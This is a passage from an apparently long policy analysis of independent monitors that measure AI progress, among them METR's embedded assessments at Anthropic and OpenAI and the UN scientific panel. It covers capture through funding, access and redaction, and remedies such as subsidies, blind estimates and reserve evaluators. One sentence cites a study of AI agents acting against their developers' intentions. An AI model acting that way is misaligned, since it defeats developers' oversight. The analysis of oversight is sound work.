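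Economists also had years of honest data from before 2007. They built an index from the provincial figures, using weights that made it match the official index for the years when the official index was reliable. They could then see when the two diverged and how large the gap became. There is no trusted earlier series to compare with METR's main estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic, so a reader couldn't spot a sudden break like the fall from 1.1% to 0.4%.

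Argentines also knew which way their government wanted the figure to go, but with AI the direction is less clear. A developer might want a low estimate of its progress to avoid regulation or a threshold in its own safety policy, or a high one to impress investors. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that even warnings of catastrophe work as advertising for AI companies. A reader who suspects a bias but can't tell its direction can't apply a ten-point correction.

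A developer could also influence a monitor by giving honest evaluators a selection of records that pointed one way. The evaluators would then publish a biased estimate in good faith. Because the developer had not dismissed anyone or asked for a false number, no angry former staff would tell the public about it.

### The terms for assessors inside AI companies

There is no public evidence that an AI company has done this or otherwise captured an outside assessor. METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic while working with it. According to Brinsa, METR used figures in the private version of Anthropic's August risk report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Only someone with access to the private report could have made that criticism. However, the agreements that give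 assessors access also give companies several ways to influence them, whether or not the companies do so.

Money is the most familiar means of capture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic said when it announced the deal that pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That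 gives Accenture a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, though it also has a reputation with other clients to protect.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is taking no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's project looks a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but it is still awkward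 for Goodfire to assess a possible buyer.

Access may matter more than money, because an assessor can find another funder, but only OpenAI can grant access to its internal systems. Six METR employees now work at Anthropic with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Even so, Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models for its November assessment. OpenAI's terms are narrower. Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks there, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Mowshowitz considers this a retreat from OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

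The companies can also withhold evidence from the published reports. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but for the November assessment it could redact any information that wasn't already public. It said its redactions were meant to remove details that could help other developers move faster, which is believable given the subject. METR's earlier study of four companies, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, dealt with the risk that AI agents might act against their developers' intentions. Apart from cases marked in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. How fast a company improves its models is a more valuable secret, so the companies have the most reason to redact the evidence that outsiders most need.

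The table compares the main terms, including those in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Selected models, training data and records |
| What the company can redact | Non-public information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
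| Other limits on publishing | None announced | No results about models used only inside OpenAI | Nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Can the assessor tell readers that restrictions affected its conclusions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row, the right to report redactions and refusals, matters most for capture. Reporting them gives readers grounds for suspicion, which brings private investigation back. METR used this right in November to disclose Anthropic's redactions, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Transluce plans to list every request for access that OpenAI declined. But METR found some of the redactions hard even to describe without revealing the secret, and readers learn only that evidence is missing, not which conclusion it supported. Transluce will give its unredacted report to a safety committee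 of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body with some power over the company will see everything, but that committee is part of the foundation that oversees OpenAI.

Contracts don't cover friendships between a monitor's staff and the employees of the companies it assesses. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small, too close to Anthropic and dependent on access that Anthropic can take away. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The comparison is partly fair, but ties aren't evidence of a distorted finding, and METR disclosed them itself. Few people have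 the skills to evaluate the most advanced AI, and many of them know one another, so a rule as strict as the one for auditors might leave hardly anyone to do the work.

### The independence of the UN panel

The UN's scientific panel on AI has no such agreement with a developer, and the debate over its independence has mostly concerned government influence. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke describes the negotiations, in which he represented a bloc of 134 developing countries. These countries wanted governments to have some say in the panel's administration and a larger role in nominating its experts. Rich countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to keep technology companies from influencing the panel. They also limited the UN itself to administrative support, partly because UN agencies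 compete with one another for money and authority over AI.

In the older panels on climate change and biodiversity, by contrast, governments help set the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries, while scientists assess the evidence. Governments can weaken a summary, but they do so under formal rules and in front of rival governments that want different things. The process is also too slow for measuring the pace of AI, since the climate panel takes six or seven years to complete each round of reports.

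Governments couldn't agree on detailed principles for the AI panel, so they adopted a vague resolution that left its rules of procedure open. Oweke also notes that four of its 40 experts have their main jobs at large American technology companies. They can't outvote the other 36, but they may know more than most of their colleagues about what is happening inside the companies, and the others might reasonably defer to them on such questions. The panel can't easily do without such people, since most of the knowledge it needs is in the companies.

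Salvaggio criticizes how the preliminary report defines AI. The 2019 definition by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, referred to "human-defined objectives", while the panel's definition describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" and doesn't mention humans. Salvaggio thinks this helps the industry by drawing attention away from the people who design the systems. But he also quotes the report's statement that harm comes mainly from decisions about design and deployment, which a captured panel would be unlikely to write. Other bodies had dropped the reference to human-defined objectives before the panel existed, so the new definition is weak evidence that anyone influenced the panel.

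Industry is more likely to influence the panel through the existing research it compiles. Oweke points out that industry pays for much AI research, which tilts it towards commercial uses and away from effects on society. If companies publish the results that suit them and withhold the rest, the panel could repeat the slant even if no member had a conflict of interest. To avoid this, the panel would need studies by people with no reason to withhold unwelcome results, since vetting its members wouldn't prevent it.

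## Ways to keep independent investigation going

A good public monitor makes others less willing to pay for studies by people who have no reason to hide unwelcome results. Governments and funders could respond in several ways, but no one has tested any of them on AI monitors.

### Paying for private investigation

The simplest payment is a grant that covers part of the cost of research, which lowers c, the price of a unit of private precision. In the constant-cost example with α = 0.5, halving c roughly doubles private precision at τ = 3. A grant can also cover part of a team's standing cost. At τ = 3, a team is worth about 0.05 to a party before standing costs, so a grant of 0.05 would be just enough to keep a team with a standing cost of 0.1.

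The funder can't easily check what the money bought. A developer could bill ordinary product testing as evaluation, and a consultancy could deliver a long report that mostly repeats METR's figures. *Investment Subsidies with Spillovers and Endogenous Private Information* (Colombo, Femminis and Pavan, 2025) studies this problem. In its model, each firm chooses how precisely to estimate the profitability of a new technology, such as AI, and then decides whether to adopt it. When one firm adopts, the technology becomes more productive for other adopters, but the firm isn't paid for that benefit, so it has too little reason to adopt. The government can't observe what a firm has learned, but it can see which firms adopt and, later, how profitable the technology was, so it subsidizes adoption instead of research.

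A constant subsidy doesn't work properly when firms choose how much to learn as well as whether to adopt. It would be enough if their information were fixed, because it would then only have to persuade the firms that are close to adopting. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and a developer is considering a new safeguard that would earn it $2 million if progress is fast and lose it $4 million if progress is slow. Other companies would gain $4 million if progress is fast and nothing if it is slow.

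| Payoff from the safeguard, in millions of dollars | Fast progress | Slow progress | Value of finding out first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, no subsidy | +2 | −4 | 1 |
| Developer, constant subsidy of 2 | +4 | −2 | 1 |
| Developer, subsidy of 4 only if progress is fast | +6 | −4 | 2 |
| Everyone together | +6 | −4 | 2 |

Either subsidy persuades an uninformed developer to install the safeguard, which is the right choice if nobody knows more. But under the constant subsidy, learning the truth is worth only half as much to the developer as to society as a whole. Colombo and colleagues proved that a subsidy gives firms the right incentives to learn and to use what they learn if the subsidy equals the benefit to others under the conditions that actually occur. If the government doesn't know what research costs, it also has to account for how many firms adopted.

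This solution requires someone to establish afterwards how fast AI progressed. A subsidy based on the monitor's next report would pay developers to predict that report, including its mistakes. A government could instead use events that are harder to dispute, such as whether a released model can do a specified job by a given date, though these measure only part of the pace of progress.

The 2025 model has no monitor, so it can't be used to estimate how much crowding out a subsidy could undo, but the constant-cost example gives a rough idea. Suppose each party receives a payment that shrinks by the square of the distance between its decision and the truth. This doubles the total stakes and halves α to 0.25, because being right now matters more relative to matching the others. Private precision becomes 14.1 − 1.33τ. At τ = 3 each party buys 10.1 units instead of 4, and at τ = 5 it buys 7.5 instead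 of none.

### Publishing the materials behind a verdict

A monitor can also lower c by publishing its data, tasks and methods. According to its *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026), METR has released Hawk, its software for running large numbers of evaluations in the cloud, for use by others, including at least one government unit. Hawk makes tasks cheaper to run but doesn't supply them, so evaluators who write their own don't inherit the errors in METR's. Reusing METR's tasks and its measurements of how long they take humans saves far more money but leaves those measurements unchecked.

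Publishing tasks can also ruin them, and a monitor that releases its best ones could lose years of work. AI models may memorize published solutions during training, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that evaluators increasingly keep their test data private for this reason. The panel adds that realistic tests, in which an AI has to act and not just answer questions, are expensive, and that few organisations have invested enough to build them.

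As a compromise, the monitor could publish tasks once they are too easy for the best models, and lend current tasks to other evaluators in confidence. Outsiders could then time how long people take on the old tasks and check the monitor's past figures. But the monitor would choose who gets to check its current figures.

### Writing down an estimate first

A monitor could ask governments, developers and analysts to submit their own estimates before it publishes its assessment, so that the assessment can't influence those estimates before anyone has compared them. This doesn't change c or τ.

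In the constant-cost example at τ = 3, the parties give the monitor's figure a weight of 60% in their decisions. If the monitor has a hidden bias of 1, their average decision differs from its figure by 0.4. If the parties recorded their private estimates before seeing that figure, those estimates would differ from it by 1 on average. This gap is two and a half times as large, so the bias would be easier to detect.

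The best evidence comes from Estimize, a website where professionals, students and others forecast companies' earnings. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, could see which users had looked at other people's forecasts before making their own. Those who looked made slightly better forecasts, but the average of their forecasts was worse. This is possible because

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread of the forecasts

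Suppose the true figure is 10 and two people independently forecast 8 and 12. Their average is right. If the second person sees the first forecast and lowers their own from 12 to 10, their forecast becomes correct, but the average falls to 9.

Users who look at other forecasts may know less to begin with, so Da and Huang ran an experiment with Estimize in 2015. The site hid other users' forecasts from randomly selected people, and the researchers paired each blind forecast with one made at about the same time by a user who could see the others. The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate for 62 of 103 earnings announcements. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would occur about 2% of the time. In a pilot with 13 stocks, users first forecast blind, then saw the other forecasts and could revise their own. The average of the original forecasts was significantly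 more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten stocks and less accurate for two.

The experiment convinced Estimize, which since November 2015 has hidden other users' forecasts until a user submits their own. For the same companies, how often its average forecast was more accurate than Wall Street's rose from 56.7% before the change to 64.1% in the year after. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because other things may also have changed.

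Blind users could still see the Wall Street average, so the benefit didn't depend on hiding every public estimate from them. That is encouraging for AI, where METR's earlier figures are already public. But a government with no evaluators could only submit a guess, and the jar experiment showed that the promise of a coming report can make an undecided party investigate less. Estimize also rewarded accuracy with points and prizes, which it could do because companies soon announced their real earnings. If an AI monitor scored submissions against its own figure, people would try to guess that figure.

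The administrative cost would be small. If developers objected that their estimates reveal commercial secrets, an outside body could collect the estimates and publish only the average and the spread. With only four or five developers, though, even the average might reveal some of those secrets.

### Several monitors

A second monitor does little to increase private effort. Two monitors with a precision of 2 each and unrelated errors provide the same public precision as one monitor with a precision of 4, so the parties cut their own research just as much. But a mistake in one monitor does less damage when there are two. In the constant-cost example at τ = 4, a hidden bias of 1 in a single monitor shifts the average decision by 0.8. If only one of two equally good monitors has that bias, the shift is 0.4, and their disagreement might alert somebody to the bias.

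Most of this advantage disappears if the monitors share sources. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how many independent sources a group of related ones is worth. If J sources are equally precise and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, the answer is

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

| Number of monitors | Worth if ρ = 0 | Worth if ρ = 0.5 | Worth if ρ = 0.8 |
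|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.8 | 1.22 |
| No limit | No limit | 2 | 1.25 |

A thousand monitors with a correlation of 0.8 between them would be worth less than 1.25 independent ones. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* concludes that consulting many experts often isn't worth the cost.

Nobody has estimated ρ for AI monitors, but they overlap a good deal. The UN panel took its chart of accelerating progress from Epoch AI, and half of that chart shows METR's time horizons. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced MirrorCode, a test developed with METR in which AI has to rebuild real programs from scratch. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, also chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl), which lists Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research as a contributor. These people and organisations have good reasons to work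 together. The shared data are a bigger problem than the shared people, because a report by the same chair can still rest on different evidence.

A funder who wants an independent second monitor should pay for new tasks and for different people to time them, which is the expensive part, before paying for another report. Even with separate funding, the second monitor would compete with METR for the same few experts and need access to the same few companies, and those companies could favour whichever monitor was easier to deal with.

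The UN panel complains that countries have no comparable standards for evaluation, and it wants shared standards of evidence. Common rules for reporting results would make disagreements between monitors easier to see, but if the monitors also used the same tests, they would stop disagreeing and lose the chance to notice a mistake in the tests.

### Keeping the verdict out of automatic rules

If a law takes effect whenever a monitor's figure passes a threshold, companies have to plan for the figure as well as the truth. If a fifth of each party's ideal action depends on the monitor's figure, and the rest still depends on the truth and the other parties, private precision in the constant-cost example at τ = 3 falls from 4 units to 1.7. The rule also makes capture more profitable, as Argentina's inflation-linked bonds did.

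American financial regulators have tried to undo such an arrangement. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission began officially recognizing certain credit rating agencies, which let financial institutions satisfy some rules by holding assets that those agencies rated highly. *Credit Ratings in Financial Regulation* (Soroushian, 2016) reports that some companies let ratings replace their own evaluation of securities. Thomas McGuire, an executive at the rating agency Moody's, warned in 1995 that borrowers would end up paying for "a license from a government" instead of credibility with investors. In 2007 the agencies began downgrading huge numbers of mortgage securities, some of which quickly fell from high grades to junk.

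Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules and find substitutes. The SEC did not finish until June 2023, when it changed Regulation M on its third attempt in 15 years, according to Davis Polk's *SEC removes references to credit ratings from Regulation M* (2023).

The most common substitute for a credit rating was a written definition. For instance, a bank must now decide for itself whether a borrower has "adequate capacity" to repay, and its regulator can reject the bank's reasoning. According to freewritings.law's *SEC adopts final rules to remove and replace credit ratings references* (2023), the lead manager of the sale of some bonds under Regulation M must calculate that the probability of default is no higher than 0.055%. Such rules require private investigation, but by firms that profit from a favourable answer. They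 can also be cruder. Soroushian notes that an earlier international standard sorted corporate bonds into four levels of risk, while the new American rules had only one.

Investors kept using ratings in their own contracts. *The Use of Credit Ratings in the Delegated Management of Fixed Income* (Baghai, Becker and Pitschner, 2022) examined the mandates that set out what bond funds may buy. The share of American funds whose mandates referred to ratings rose from 90.0% in 2010 to 94.4% in 2020, and the European share rose from 46.8% in 2012 to 65.8% in 2021. Ratings are free to investors and use a familiar scale, and funds may need to promise limits on risk to attract customers. A fund manager can still do original research within those limits, so these figures don't prove that private investigation declined. They do suggest that Mollengarden, a legal critic of section 939A, was right that deleting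 ratings from regulations was a poor match for the problem of investors relying too much on them.

The replacement can also be worse than the original. State insurance regulators, whom section 939A didn't cover, began their own reform in 2009. They hired the investment company PIMCO, and later its competitor BlackRock, to estimate losses on mortgage securities, and used the estimates instead of ratings to decide how much capital insurers needed. *Regulatory reform and risk-taking* (Becker and Opp, 2013) found that by 2012 insurers needed $3.73 billion in capital for these securities, when the old system would have required $19.36 billion, and that they took more risk. *Rethinking the Use of Credit Ratings in Capital Regulations* (Hanley and Nikolova, 2021) found that insurers benefited by becoming less likely to sell securities in distress, but could also buy more low-rated ones with much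 less capital. Since 2015 BlackRock has been the only company providing the estimates.

An AI law could let a monitor's figure trigger a review rather than decide the outcome. The regulator would have to consider at least one estimate based on other data and explain its decision publicly. This would take longer and give officials more room to yield to industry pressure, whereas a fixed threshold is awkward to ignore. A regulator without technical staff would probably follow the monitor anyway.

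### A reserve of evaluators

Private teams that have closed may not reopen when a public monitor gets worse, because each waits for the others to act. A funder could avoid this by paying the standing costs of a reserve team in advance. The team wouldn't make private estimates much more precise while the monitor was working well, but if it declined, the team would shorten the time when nobody had a good estimate.

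Soroushian explains that insurance regulators' national association employs analysts who assess securities that have no rating, and that state regulators can ask them to review a rated security if they have doubts. This regular work keeps the analysts' skills current. For mortgage securities, the regulators instead hired companies that are large investors themselves, and Soroushian suggests checking that such companies don't use what they learn to help their other businesses.

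An AI reserve would need regular work too, because one that did nothing until an emergency would probably lose its best staff to AI companies. The reserve could repeat a small part of the monitor's measurements every year, with its own tasks and participants. The results would also reveal errors while the monitor was still operating. At the prices used earlier, timing three people on each of 20 week-long tasks would cost $240,000, plus salaries and computing.

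The reserve would also need access arranged in advance. If Anthropic or OpenAI had to approve each evaluator after the monitor failed, the reserve might wait for months, and a company that had helped to capture the monitor would have a strong reason to refuse. Governments could make access transferable by law, but they would have to settle questions of security and trade secrets before they knew which evaluators would need it. Several smaller countries could share the cost by lending staff to one reserve, although they would then all depend on it.

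### Publishing less, or publishing later

The most contested remedy is for the monitor to withhold information, which lowers τ so that others investigate more. Kool and colleagues recommended this for central banks whose information is moderately precise, while Ui's results on robust disclosure mostly support publishing.

In the constant-cost example, reducing τ from 3 to 1 raises private precision from 4 to 8 units. If only the parties' own losses count, as in the beauty contest, the total loss rises from 0.12 to 0.14. If outsiders bear three quarters of the damage, it falls from 0.36 to 0.32. In the rising-cost example, where each further unit of research costs more than the last, withholding changes the total loss by less than 1% even when outsiders are included. Withholding therefore reduces the total loss appreciably only if the harm to outsiders is large and the cost of each further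 unit of research hardly rises, and nobody has measured either for AI.

Withholding figures has clear drawbacks. A government that does no research of its own gets nothing in return for the lost information, and the variance of its estimate triples from 0.33 to 1. The people who produced the figures would still know them and might share them with friends in government and industry. Readers might also suspect that the monitor had worse reasons for withholding them.

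Delaying access to an assessment is a better option. Estimize kept its average but hid it from users until they had submitted a forecast. A monitor could likewise announce a publication date, collect estimates from others and then publish everything it has. It should release evidence of immediate danger without delay, because a few weeks' warning could matter more than any independent estimate. Monitors can also display a range more prominently than a single figure. Readers would still have all the information, and might be less overconfident in the figure.

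The table matches each remedy to the failure it mainly addresses.

| Remedy | What it changes | Failure it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Grants and subsidies | Lower c or standing cost, or higher stakes in being right | Too little effort |
| Published data, tasks and methods | Lower c | Too little effort, but reuse can spread shared error |
| Estimates recorded first | Less influence of the public figure on private estimates | Shared error |
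| Several monitors with separate data and funding | Smaller effect of one monitor's bias | Shared error and capture |
| No automatic trigger in rules | Less reason to plan for the figure itself | Capture and too little effort |
| Reserve of evaluators | Standing cost paid in advance | Capture and shared error |
| Publishing less | Lower τ | Too little effort, at the price of public knowledge |
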